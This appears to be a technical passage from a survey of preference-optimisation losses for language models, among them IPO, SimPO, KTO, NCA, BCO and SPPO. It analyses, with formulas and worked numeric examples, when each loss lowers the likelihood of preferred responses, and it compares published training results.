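The IPO update reverses once the margin passes its target. If the margin in the example overshoots to 8 when the target is 5, the next updates push it back down, and the preferred response regains about 1 nat of log-probability. If the preferred response had been gaining log-probability instead, the same correction would lower it. Razin and colleagues prove that with one pair and infinitely small steps the margin never passes the target, so an overshoot must come from finite steps or from the updates for other pairs.

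A small target can leave a pair ranked the wrong way round, because the target is measured relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. With a target of 5, the loss reaches zero when the gap has shrunk from 10 nats to 5, and the rejected response is then still about 150 times more probable than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves more generally that a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly if the reference favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\tau)$. A target of 50 would correct this pair, but the required change in the gap would be ten times as large, which leaves more room for displacement.

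### What IPO would do with complete data

The level is free only because the data leave most responses out. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse the opposite case, in which the comparisons cover every possible response and the true preference rates are known. The loss then has a single optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(s(y)/\tau\big)$$

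Here $s(y)$ is the average win rate of response $y$ against responses drawn from the sampling distribution. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no response can lose more than $1/\tau$ nats at this optimum of the objective behind IPO, which is 10 nats at $\tau=0.1$. The IPO loss on an ordinary dataset does not impose this limit.

Even at this optimum, some preferred responses become less likely. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference model and equally often sampled, and every rater ranks A above B and B above C. At $\tau=0.1$ the formula gives:

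| Response | Average win rate | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.333 | 0.964 | +1.06 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.034 | −2.27 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.333 | 0.001 | −5.60 |

B loses 2.27 nats, even though it is the preferred response in the pair B–C. This is the right outcome, because the probability has gone to A, which everyone prefers to B. The mean log-ratio of the preferred responses over the three pairs is −0.05, so even this ideal outcome barely counts as likelihood displacement. The margins are 3.3 for A–B and B–C and 6.7 for A–C, so none equals the target of 5. No model can meet the target on all three pairs at once, because the margin for A–C is the sum of the other two.

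Training in several rounds weakens the target further. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the margin can grow by another $1/(2\tau)$ each time, so four rounds at a target of 5 allow 20 nats from the original model. Chen and colleagues study such loops when the model also generates the responses for the next comparisons. They prove that aggressive updates can make the model oscillate without settling if the preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). If the preferences follow a strong consistent ranking, the model can collapse onto a few responses. They find similar behaviour in DPO and identify settings under which the process is stable.

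### SLiC, REBEL and GPO

Three other losses belong to the same family. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge, $\max\{0,\;\delta-(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))\}$. This term has no reference model, and its gradient is zero once the preferred response leads by more than $\delta$ nats. In the running example of −50 and −52 nats, the lead is already 2, so with $\delta=1$ the pair would contribute nothing.

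REBEL takes its target from a reward model $r$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{REBEL}}=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\left[\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}(\rho_w-\rho_l)-\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

The target margin is $\eta$ times the difference between the two rewards. With $\eta=10$, rewards of 3.0 and 2.5 give a target of 5 nats, while rewards of 3.0 and 0.5 give 25. This could limit displacement for pairs of very similar responses, where the risk is highest, because a reward model may well give both responses nearly the same score. But the smaller target would only weaken the push without changing its direction, as a larger $\tau$ does in IPO.

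GPO is a family of losses of the form $f(\beta\cdot\text{margin})$, where $f$ is any convex function that is decreasing at the margin's initial value. Taking $f(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ gives DPO, and $f(z)=(z-\frac12)^2$ gives the survey's form of IPO.

| Loss | Target | Update past the target |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | not applicable, the push only weakens |
| IPO | margin of 1/(2τ) | reverses |
| SLiC | lead of δ in log-probability | stops |
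| REBEL | margin of η times the reward difference | reverses |

These losses are all margin-based, so while the margin is below its target, training on a single pair lowers the likelihood of the preferred response under the same condition as in DPO.

### DPO and IPO on one-token answers

Razin and colleagues ran their single-prompt experiment with both losses. In the SFT round beforehand, they labelled each prompt with a word drawn at random from a small set, such as "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" and "Absolutely". The preferred token's probability therefore usually started well below 1, and in most runs it rose at first.

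Each run then lasted 100 steps, and the researchers discarded runs whose loss rose at any step. The table shows the largest drop they report for the preferred token and its net change by step 100, which has to be taken from their lists of the three tokens that gained most.

| Model and pair | DPO, largest drop | DPO, net change | IPO, largest drop | IPO, net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | +0.18 | 0.89 → 0.74 | +0.79 |
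| OLMo-1B, No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | close to zero or negative | 0.88 → 0.01 | negative in most runs |
| Gemma-2B, Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | +0.71 | 0.07 → 0.06 | +0.91 |
| Gemma-2B, No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | +0.84 | 0.62 → 0.59 | +0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B, Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | probably negative | 0.99 → 0.95 | +0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | +0.86 | 0.91 → 0.66 | +0.88 |

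Judged only by the largest drops, IPO looks much safer than DPO in five of the six rows. The most striking difference is for Llama-3-8B and "Yes", where the drop is 0.96 under DPO and 0.04 under IPO. But for OLMo-1B and "No", the drop is 0.84 under DPO and 0.87 under IPO, so a target for the margin did not protect the preferred token there.

We cannot rank the two losses from this comparison, because the runs differed in more than the loss. DPO ran at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and IPO at 10⁻⁸, since IPO was unstable at higher rates. The optimiser, RMSProp, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the learning rate largely determines how fast the parameters change, and IPO probably changed them much less in its 100 steps. The coefficients differed too: $\beta$ was 0.1 and $\tau$ was 0.01, which sets IPO's target at 50 nats. With larger values of $\tau$, training hardly changed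 the log-probabilities, as expected with a smaller target.

The lists of gaining tokens suggest that the gap arises at least partly because IPO changes the model more slowly than DPO. Under DPO, Llama-3-8B's "Yes" had gained 0.53 by step 5. By step 25 it was among the three largest gainers in only seven of the ten runs, with an average gain of 0.24, and by step 100 it had dropped out of the list in all ten. Under IPO, "Yes" had gained 0.18 by step 5, 0.50 by step 25 and 0.48 by step 100. The IPO runs may have ended just as "Yes" was starting to fall.

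The largest drop between any two steps also differs from displacement, because it can start from a peak that the token reached only during training. Under DPO, the probability of "Sure" fell by 0.59 at some point but still finished 0.86 above its starting value. The preferred token ended with a higher probability than it started with in four of the six DPO rows and five of the six IPO rows, so most rows show large swings during training rather than a lower final probability.

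In the exceptions, the preferred token had dropped out of the published lists, so its probability has to be inferred. For Llama-3-8B under DPO, three other spellings of "yes" had together gained about 0.97 in probability by step 100, which leaves at most 0.03 for "Yes". The IPO figures for the same pair imply a starting probability of about 0.5. If the DPO runs started from a similar level, "Yes" lost most of its probability, and nearly all of it went to answers with the same meaning.

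For OLMo-1B under IPO, "no" and "No" with a leading space had gained nearly all the probability by step 100. In most runs, the third-highest change was a tiny loss, so the original "No" must have lost probability too. Under DPO, "No" was missing from the list of largest gains in seven of eight runs, so it either gained less than about 0.01 or lost probability.

The OLMo-1B lists also show that the experiment's best-known effect, that teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes", was temporary in these runs. Under DPO, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 it was no longer among the top gainers in any run, and " no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. The same shift happened more slowly under IPO, with "Yes" up by 0.50 at step 25 and " no" up by 0.94 at step 100. A developer who stopped training during the catastrophic phase would still have had a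 model that gave the opposite answer.

### IPO on full-length responses

The same researchers' experiment on refusing unsafe prompts allows a fairer comparison because it used the same learning rate for DPO and IPO. After one epoch, the mean log-probability of the preferred responses in the training set had changed as follows (averages of three runs, with standard deviations).

| Model | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.01 |
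|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | −59.2 ± 5.3 | −73.4 ± 11.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −48.1 ± 22.1 | −65.9 ± 18.5 |

Three runs with this much spread are too few to conclude that IPO is worse, but they provide no evidence that it is better. Each change is the difference between the start and end of training, so it is displacement in the full sense. IPO too made the models refuse less often.

The falls under IPO are larger than the target margin of 50 nats. If Gemma-2B-IT's average margin had reached the target exactly, the rejected responses would have lost about 123 nats. The fall shared by both responses was therefore larger than the separation between them, which is what IPO controls. In the two-gradient example, the preferred response loses only a third of the margin.

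Razin and colleagues again used IPO at $\tau=0.01$ to train on pairs that contrasted a human-labelled refusal with a response that complied with the request. The log-probability of the preferred responses rose by 27.4 nats in Gemma-2B-IT and 26.2 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used a lower learning rate for these pairs, but that alone would not turn a fall into a rise of that size. As with DPO, the choice of pairs influenced the direction of the change far more than the choice of loss did.

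### SimPO and its softer target

SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024), has no reference model. The reward of a response is its average log-probability per token, times $\beta$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big)\Big],\qquad a_i=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{|y_i|}\ \text{ for } i=w,l$$

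Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the two per-token averages, and $\gamma>0$ is the target for the difference between the two rewards.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains the motive for dropping the reference. DPO's implicit reward counts only the change since the reference, so it can be higher for the preferred response while the model remains more likely to write the rejected one. SimPO instead ranks responses by the model's own average log-probability per token. This ranking can still differ from the ranking by total log-probability. A response of 100 tokens at −0.5 nats each has a higher SimPO reward than one of 20 tokens at −1 each, but the model is less likely to write it, since its total log-probability is −50 against −20. *MDPO* (2025) describes the averaging as preventing the model from drifting towards longer but worse answers.

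*MDPO* also describes $\gamma$ as ensuring that the preferred response's reward exceeds the other's by at least that amount. SimPO's loss encourages this but does not guarantee it. When the difference in rewards is exactly $\gamma$, the loss is 0.693, the same as DPO's at the start of training, and its gradient with respect to the difference is half its maximum size. The loss keeps falling as the difference grows beyond $\gamma$, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at its target.

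Runs A and B show what this means for displacement. Suppose both responses have 40 tokens, with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$.

| | Start | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred | −50 | −60 | −40 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −52 | −82 | −62 |
| SimPO reward, preferred | −2.5 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| SimPO reward, rejected | −2.6 | −4.1 | −3.1 |
| SimPO loss | 1.241 | 0.644 | 0.644 |

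The two runs have the same loss, as they do under DPO. Using absolute log-probabilities in the reward does not anchor their values, because the loss subtracts one reward from the other.

Removing the reference model doesn't change the direction of a pair's update either, because the reference log-probabilities in DPO only affect how large each pair's updates are and how long they continue.

In SimPO, how long the push lasts depends on both $\gamma$ and $\beta$. With 40-token responses and $\gamma=1$, the total log-probabilities must differ by 20 nats to reach the target at $\beta=2$, but by only 4 nats at $\beta=10$. Suppose the difference starts at 2 nats and, as in the two-gradient example, the preferred response loses a third of a nat for each nat the difference grows. It would then lose 6 nats at $\beta=2$ and about 0.7 at $\beta=10$. Meng, Xia and Chen found that a large $\beta$ such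 as 10 performed better in some settings, including Llama-3-Instruct. Their finding concerns performance, but a large $\beta$ should also leave less room for displacement unless $\gamma$ rises with it.

### When length normalisation helps the preferred response

If the two responses differ in length, SimPO weights their log-probabilities unequally, by $1/|y_w|$ and $1/|y_l|$, so adding the same number of nats to both changes the loss. Suppose the preferred response has 40 tokens, the rejected one has 80, and both lose 20 nats. At $\beta=2$ the difference in reward shrinks by 0.5, so the loss rises, which discourages the change. With the lengths swapped, the difference grows by 0.5 and the loss falls, even though each response has become almost 500 million times less probable and the ratio of their probabilities has not changed.

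Razin and colleagues extend their analysis to losses with unequal weights. For SimPO and a single pair, apart from a positive factor, the preferred response's log-probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{1}{|y_l|}\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)+\Big(\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\Big)\lVert g_w\rVert^2$$

The first term has the same sign as the rate under DPO. The second is positive only if the preferred response is shorter. If it is longer, the weights make the second term negative, which lowers the rate. The table applies the formula to the two-gradient example, where $\lVert g_w\rVert^2=1$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=1.6$.

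| Tokens, preferred | Tokens, rejected | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 20 | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| 20 | 10 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.11 |

For these gradients, the preferred response gains probability only if the rejected one is more than 1.6 times as long. The table keeps the gradients fixed to isolate the effect of the weights, but in a real model the gradients would also change with length.

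That matters because the pairs with high CHES scores, which cause the most displacement under DPO, often have the longer rejected response. SimPO's weights help in just those pairs, and they hold back the preferred response in pairs where its greater length would have given it an advantage. In the simplified case where all hidden embeddings are the same unit vector, the two effects cancel exactly. A 10-token preferred response and a 20-token rejected one had a CHES score of 100, and −200 with the lengths swapped. With SimPO's weights, both become zero:

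$$\frac{10\times20}{20}-\frac{10^2}{10}=0,\qquad\frac{20\times10}{10}-\frac{20^2}{20}=0$$

More generally, with SimPO's weights, the CHES score becomes its length-normalised version multiplied by the length of the preferred response. If the approximations that Razin and colleagues used to derive the score hold for SimPO, its weights remove the part of displacement that comes from length but not the part that comes from similarity.

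Their experiments covered only DPO and IPO, so this remains a prediction, but it suggests where SimPO would still be at risk. In the refusal data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the pairs with the highest length-normalised scores tended to be those in which both responses refused or both complied. Over 70% of the prompts had two refusals, and averaging over tokens does not make two refusals less similar.

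## KTO and other losses that score each response separately

DPO, IPO and SimPO compare the two responses in a pair with each other, so the loss can fall while both responses lose probability. Other losses compare each response with a level that does not depend on the other response. The best known is KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which was designed for thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*). A fixed level penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability but does not rule it out, because KTO starts by pushing equally hard on both responses and pulls only weakly on a preferred response that has already fallen a long way. NCA, BCO and SPPO set their levels differently, and one of them largely removes this penalty.

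### How KTO scores a response

A KTO example consists of a prompt, one response and a label of desirable or undesirable. If the data come as preference pairs, developers split each pair into two examples, labelling the preferred response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a naive assumption, since the better of two responses may still be poor, but they use it in most of their experiments.

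The name refers to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people value uncertain amounts of money. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size. The original value function raises the distance from the reference point to a power, which makes optimisation unstable, so KTO uses the sigmoid, which has a similar S-shape:

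$$\mathcal L_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb E\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho-z_0)\big)&\text{desirable}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho)\big)&\text{undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here $\rho$ is the response's log-ratio, as before, and $z_0$ is the reference point. $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the desirable and undesirable examples, and both are 1 by default. The leading $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies, and it only keeps the loss from going negative.

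In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, or in other words the average log-ratio of responses that the trained model writes itself. Sampling those responses during training is slow, so KTO uses a cheap estimate. It takes the small group of examples that the hardware processes together (a microbatch), combines each prompt with the next example's response, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched combinations and replaces a negative average with zero:

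$$\hat z_0=\max\Big(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\Big)$$

The last prompt is paired with the first response. If four mismatched log-ratios are 3, −1, 2 and 0, the estimate is their average, 1. If they are −4, −1, −2 and −1, the average is −2, and the estimate is 0 because negative averages are replaced with 0. Matched responses would give a poor estimate because people often chose them for being especially good or bad. Training treats $\hat z_0$ as a constant, so no gradient passes through it.

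Ethayarajh and colleagues explain the reference point $z_0$ by noting that if a model raises the reward of desirable responses bluntly, by making all sorts of text more likely, $z_0$ also rises and the loss does not improve. The opposite case matters more for displacement. Suppose that every log-ratio, including those of the mismatched combinations, starts at zero and falls by 20 nats. Without the floor at zero, $\hat z_0$ would also fall by 20 nats and KTO's loss would not change, just as DPO's loss does not change when all log-ratios fall equally. With the floor, $\hat z_0$ stays at zero and every desirable response is 20 nats below it.

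The paper shows that DPO fits the same general scheme, with the rejected response's reward as the reference point for the preferred one. That reference point can fall along with the preferred response's reward, whereas KTO's cannot fall below its starting value.

### Separate weights for the two responses

With $z_0$ held constant, a single example contributes a gradient of this size, multiplied by the gradient of its own log-probability:

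$$a=\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big),\qquad u=\beta(\rho-z_0)$$

The weight is largest when the response is exactly at $z_0$ and shrinks on both sides. Training on a preferred and a rejected response together moves the parameters along $a_w g_w-a_l g_l$, and the preferred response's log-probability changes at the rate

$$a_w\lVert g_w\rVert^2-a_l\;g_w\cdot g_l$$

In DPO the two weights are always equal, so whether the preferred response gains or loses probability depends only on the gradients. KTO's weights differ whenever the two responses are at different distances from $z_0$. When the inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is positive, the preferred response gains probability if $a_l/a_w$ is below $\lVert g_w\rVert^2/(g_w\cdot g_l)$.

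In the two-gradient example, where $\lVert g_w\rVert^2=1$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=1.6$, that threshold is 0.625. Both log-ratios start at zero, so with equal lambdas and $z_0=0$ the two weights start equal, and KTO begins by lowering the preferred response's likelihood, as DPO does. At $\beta=0.1$ each weight is 0.025, half of DPO's 0.05. The rejected response's weight shrinks as its likelihood falls. If the preferred response's likelihood stayed at its starting level, the ratio of the rejected weight to the preferred weight would fall to 0.625 once the rejected response's log-probability had dropped by about 14 nats.

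The preferred response does move a little in the meantime. The table follows both losses with the gradients held constant and very small steps.

| Rejected response has lost | Preferred log-ratio, DPO | Preferred log-ratio, KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| 10 nats | −2.5 | −2.3 |
| 14.5 nats | −3.6 | −2.7 |
| 18 nats | −4.5 | −2.0 |
| 19.7 nats | −4.9 | 0.0 |

Under KTO, the preferred response's log-probability falls by at most 2.7 nats, then recovers and rises above its starting level, whereas under DPO it never recovers. A developer who stopped the KTO run at 10 nats would still report almost as much displacement as under DPO.

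The turning point depends on $\beta$, because the weights are functions of $\beta(\rho-z_0)$. To reach it, the rejected response's log-probability has to fall by only about 3 nats at $\beta=0.5$, but by about 140 at $\beta=0.01$. In DPO, $\beta$ could change only how far training goes. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend values from 0.01 to 0.1 for models already fine-tuned on the same data, and from 0.1 to 0.5 for reference models that are already very good. The lower range covers the most common case, SFT on the preferred responses followed by preference training, and is also where KTO resembles DPO for longest.

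A positive $z_0$ makes the turn happen earlier. With $z_0=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, both responses begin 10 nats below the reference point, and the preferred one turns when the dispreferred one has lost about 8 nats. However, $z_0$ will often be near zero. If SFT used the desirable responses and the resulting model serves as the reference, the estimate quickly approaches zero, and developers can save computation by fixing it at zero. Doing so can hurt performance. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed it at zero on UltraFeedback with a model derived from Mistral-7B, the score on the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K dropped by 4.0 points.

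The lambdas offer more direct control. For equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, the paper recommends a ratio $\lambda_D/\lambda_U$ between 1 and 1.5. At 1.5 the preferred response in the example still falls at first, but at a sixth of the speed, and it starts to rise after the rejected one has lost about 5 nats. Above 1.6 it rises from the start. But such a ratio may hurt performance, since raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 2 with $\lambda_U=1$ lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to about 43.

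Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that weighting undesirable examples more heavily may work better for tasks where avoiding bad outputs matters most, such as preventing toxicity. With $\lambda_U=1.5$ and $\lambda_D=1$, the likelihood of the preferred response in the example would start to fall more than twice as fast as with equal lambdas. This weighting would increase the risk of displacement if the preferred responses are refusals and the rejected ones closely resemble them, as in much of the safety data that Razin and colleagues used.

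Unpaired data could reduce the risk in another way, because a dataset with one response per prompt has no pairs of similar responses to the same prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this set-up by discarding one response from every pair. KTO's GSM8K score fell only from 53.5 to 50.0, still above DPO's 40.0. Examples for different prompts would still influence one another, and benchmark scores do not measure changes in the preferred responses' log-probabilities.

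### The pull fades with distance

KTO's loss distinguishes runs A and B from the first section. With $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=0$ and both lambdas at 1, the average loss of the two examples starts at 0.50. It drops to 0.27 in run B, where the preferred response gains 10 nats, and to 0.39 in run A, where it loses 10. The loss permits displacement because it still falls in run A.

Under KTO, lowering the likelihood of both responses cannot keep reducing the loss indefinitely. In the extreme case from the section on DPO, the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 100 nats and that of the rejected one by 200, and the DPO loss is close to zero. KTO's average loss is then 0.49998, almost the same as at the start. For a single pair, the average can drop below 0.25 only if the preferred response scores above $z_0$.

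KTO may correct a preferred response only weakly even when its loss is high. The sigmoid flattens as the response's reward falls far below the reference point, which reduces the response's weight in the gradient.

| Preferred response, relative to z₀ | Weight at β = 0.1, share of maximum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 nats below | 79% |
| 20 nats below | 42% |
| 50 nats below | 2.7% |
| 100 nats below | 0.02% |

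Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's gradient vanishes as its reward becomes very high or very low, provided that the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. They consider this an advantage because a desirable response with a very low reward may be mislabelled, and KTO avoids fitting it. They concede that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary. The loss treats a response that lost its probability through displacement the same way as a mislabelled one. For underfitting, they suggest a lower $\beta$ and more epochs. Lowering $\beta$ keeps the gradient from vanishing over a wider range of rewards, so that at $\beta=0.01$ a response 50 nats below $z_0$ retains 94% of the maximum weight, but it also postpones the turning point.

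They also tried replacing $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$ in the value function. This better protects a desirable response whose likelihood has fallen, because the gradient does not fade. In that experiment, however, the resulting model scored 11.0 points lower on GSM8K and 9.4 points lower on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

When raters disagree, KTO also keeps widening the margin after DPO would stop. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, DPO's loss at $\beta=0.1$ is lowest at a margin of 13.9 nats. KTO's loss, with equal lambdas and a fixed $z_0$, has no minimum at any finite margin. Four times as many examples label A desirable as undesirable, so the net push on A's log-ratio is upwards whatever its value, at 60% of the strength it would have if raters were unanimous. The net push on B's log-ratio is downwards, and each push weakens as the log-ratio moves further from $z_0$.

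### NCA: a target for the preferred response

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, set out to stop the preferred response from losing probability. Their NCA loss comes from noise contrastive estimation, a method that turns the learning of a distribution into a classification task. Here the task is to tell whether a single response came from the ideal aligned model or from the reference model. With $r_w=\beta\rho_w$ and $r_l=\beta\rho_l$, the version for preference pairs is

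$$\mathcal L_{\text{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(r_w)-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(-r_w)+\log\sigma(-r_l)\big]$$

The preferred response appears in two terms of the loss. One raises its probability and the other, at half the weight, lowers it. They balance when $\sigma(r_w)=\frac23$, or $r_w=\ln 2$. At $\beta=0.1$ this is a log-ratio of 6.9 nats, which makes the response 1,024 times as probable as under the reference model. The loss only lowers the probability of the rejected response, and this effect weakens as that probability falls.

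The two weights are equal at the start, so NCA also begins by lowering the preferred response's likelihood in the two-gradient example. It starts raising that likelihood sooner than KTO does, once the rejected response has lost roughly 8 nats. NCA's weight on the preferred response also grows as that response's likelihood falls, up to four times its initial value, whereas KTO's shrinks.

The loss also caps displacement. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss on a pair can stay below its starting value only if the preferred response has lost less than about 8.5 nats of log-probability, however far the rejected response falls. The preferred response's share of the loss is a convex function of its log-ratio, so the same cap applies to the average over a dataset. If the training loss has gone down at all, the mean log-probability of the preferred responses cannot have dropped by more than about 8.5 nats. The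 cap is proportional to $1/\beta$, so at $\beta=0.01$ it is about 85 nats, a much weaker guarantee.

### BCO: a level that can sink

*Binary Classifier Optimization* has the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as KTO. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), the researchers tested it on StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, after SFT. The model acts as a classifier of good and bad responses, with the implicit reward as its score:

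$$\mathcal L_{\text{BCO}}=-\mathbb E_{\text{up}}\big[\log\sigma(r-\delta)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{down}}\big[\log\sigma(\delta-r)\big]$$

According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), BCO's loss is an upper bound on DPO's, and the shift $\delta$, the average implicit reward of the positive and negative examples, makes the bound tighter. The shift is a drawback for displacement because it moves with the rewards. If every response loses 20 nats, $\delta$ falls by as much as each reward does, and the loss does not change. If $\delta$ stayed at zero, BCO would compare rewards with a fixed level, and the gradient raising the preferred response's reward would not fade as that reward fell. For one pair at $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response could then lose at most about 11 nats before the loss exceeded its starting value.

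With a single pair, $\delta$ lies halfway between the two rewards, so each response is half a margin from $\delta$ and the two weights are equal. BCO then reduces to a margin-based loss and moves the preferred response in the same direction as DPO. With many pairs, $\delta$ is common to all of them. If both rewards in a pair are below $\delta$, BCO pushes the preferred response up more strongly than it pushes the rejected one down. BCO can therefore correct pairs whose rewards have fallen further than the rest, but it has nothing to stop rewards from falling across the whole dataset. KTO avoids this because its reference point has a floor at zero.

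### SPPO: a target for every response

SPPO (self-play preference optimisation) works on responses that the current model writes. In each round, as *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes, the model generates $K$ responses per prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each one beats the others. If all $K$ responses enter the data, this takes on the order of $K^2$ comparisons per prompt. The loss then gives each response its own target:

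$$\mathcal L_{\text{SPPO}}=\mathbb E\left[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\big(\hat P(y)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the round and $\hat P(y)$ is the estimated win rate. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* prints the square on the inner bracket only. The square has to cover the whole difference, because the loss as printed would keep falling as every response in the data lost probability.

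With $\eta=20$, a response that wins 80% of its comparisons has a target of +6 nats, and one that wins 20% has a target of −6. The pull on a response is proportional to its distance from the target, with no upper limit. In the two-gradient example, the preferred response still dips slightly at first because the two pushes are equal, but it ends at +6. A response that wins 40% of its comparisons has a target of −2, so SPPO by design lowers some responses that would count as preferred in some pairs.

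The targets cannot all be met. When each response is compared with all $K$ responses, including itself, the average win rate is one half, so the targets average zero. But the responses are sampled from $\pi_t$, so their average log-ratio must become negative once the model changes, by the KL argument in the section on DPO. The squared loss spreads this shortfall over the responses. Each round uses the latest model as its reference, so the next round does not recover probability lost in the previous one.

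*S-SPPO* (2026) argues that the win rate's distance from one half is uncalibrated, and adjusts it by how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are. If the adjustment reduces the targets for similar responses, it would shrink the initial dip without reversing it, as the smaller targets in REBEL do.

The next table shows these losses applied to runs A and B, with $\beta=0.1$. SPPO's targets are +6 and −6, and each of its entries is a sum over the two responses.

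| Loss | Level for the preferred response | Pull far below that level | Start | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | depends only on the margin | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| KTO, z₀ = 0 | above z₀ | fades | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.269 |
| NCA | log-ratio of (ln 2)/β | grows to a maximum | 1.386 | 1.494 | 1.127 |
| BCO, δ = 0 | above δ | grows to a maximum | 1.386 | 1.362 | 0.627 |
| BCO, δ between the two rewards | above δ | cannot fall below δ while it leads | 1.386 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
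| SPPO | η(P̂ − ½) | grows without limit | 72 | 832 | 32 |

Only NCA and SPPO rate run A as worse than no training.

### What happened in training

Razin and colleagues do not list KTO, ORPO or SPPO among the losses that their theory covers, which leaves open whether these three displace.

In the original KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable examples both decline, so KTO can cause likelihood displacement. They add that the desirable rewards may stay flat even under ideal settings if the reference model has already been through SFT, since such a model is hard to improve on.

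The fading pull may explain the warning. Suppose one oversized step lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 50 nats and that of the rejected one by 200, the same ratio as at the start of the two-gradient example. The rejected response then has almost no weight left, and the preferred one has only 2.7% of the maximum. The preferred response will recover slowly at best, while examples closer to the reference point dominate the updates. Developers use high learning rates with KTO. The paper finds that the best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's, and it recommends a default of 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with DPO's default of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for 8-billion-parameter models.

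In the most direct comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained Eurus-7B, a reasoning model they had built from Mistral-7B by SFT, separately with DPO, KTO and NCA. They used 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solution steps from their own UltraInteract dataset and 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In all three runs, the rejected rewards kept falling and the margin kept growing. The preferred rewards fell under DPO but kept rising under KTO and NCA, ending highest under KTO.

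| Benchmark | SFT only | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode (programming) | 20.0 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 55.5 | 50.6 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| MATH | 32.6 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| GSM-Plus (maths) | 52.1 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 54.9 |
| Multi-turn maths | 28.4 | 32.4 | 43.6 | 38.7 |
| Average of 12 tests | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 |

DPO lowered the score on eight of the 12 tests. The three losses rank in the same order by final preferred reward as by average score, though three runs are weak evidence for a correlation. Yuan and colleagues suggest that high preferred rewards matter especially for reasoning, where correct answers are rare among all possible ones. At 70 billion parameters, the DPO run failed, while NCA averaged 59.0 and KTO 58.4, against 57.1 for SFT alone.

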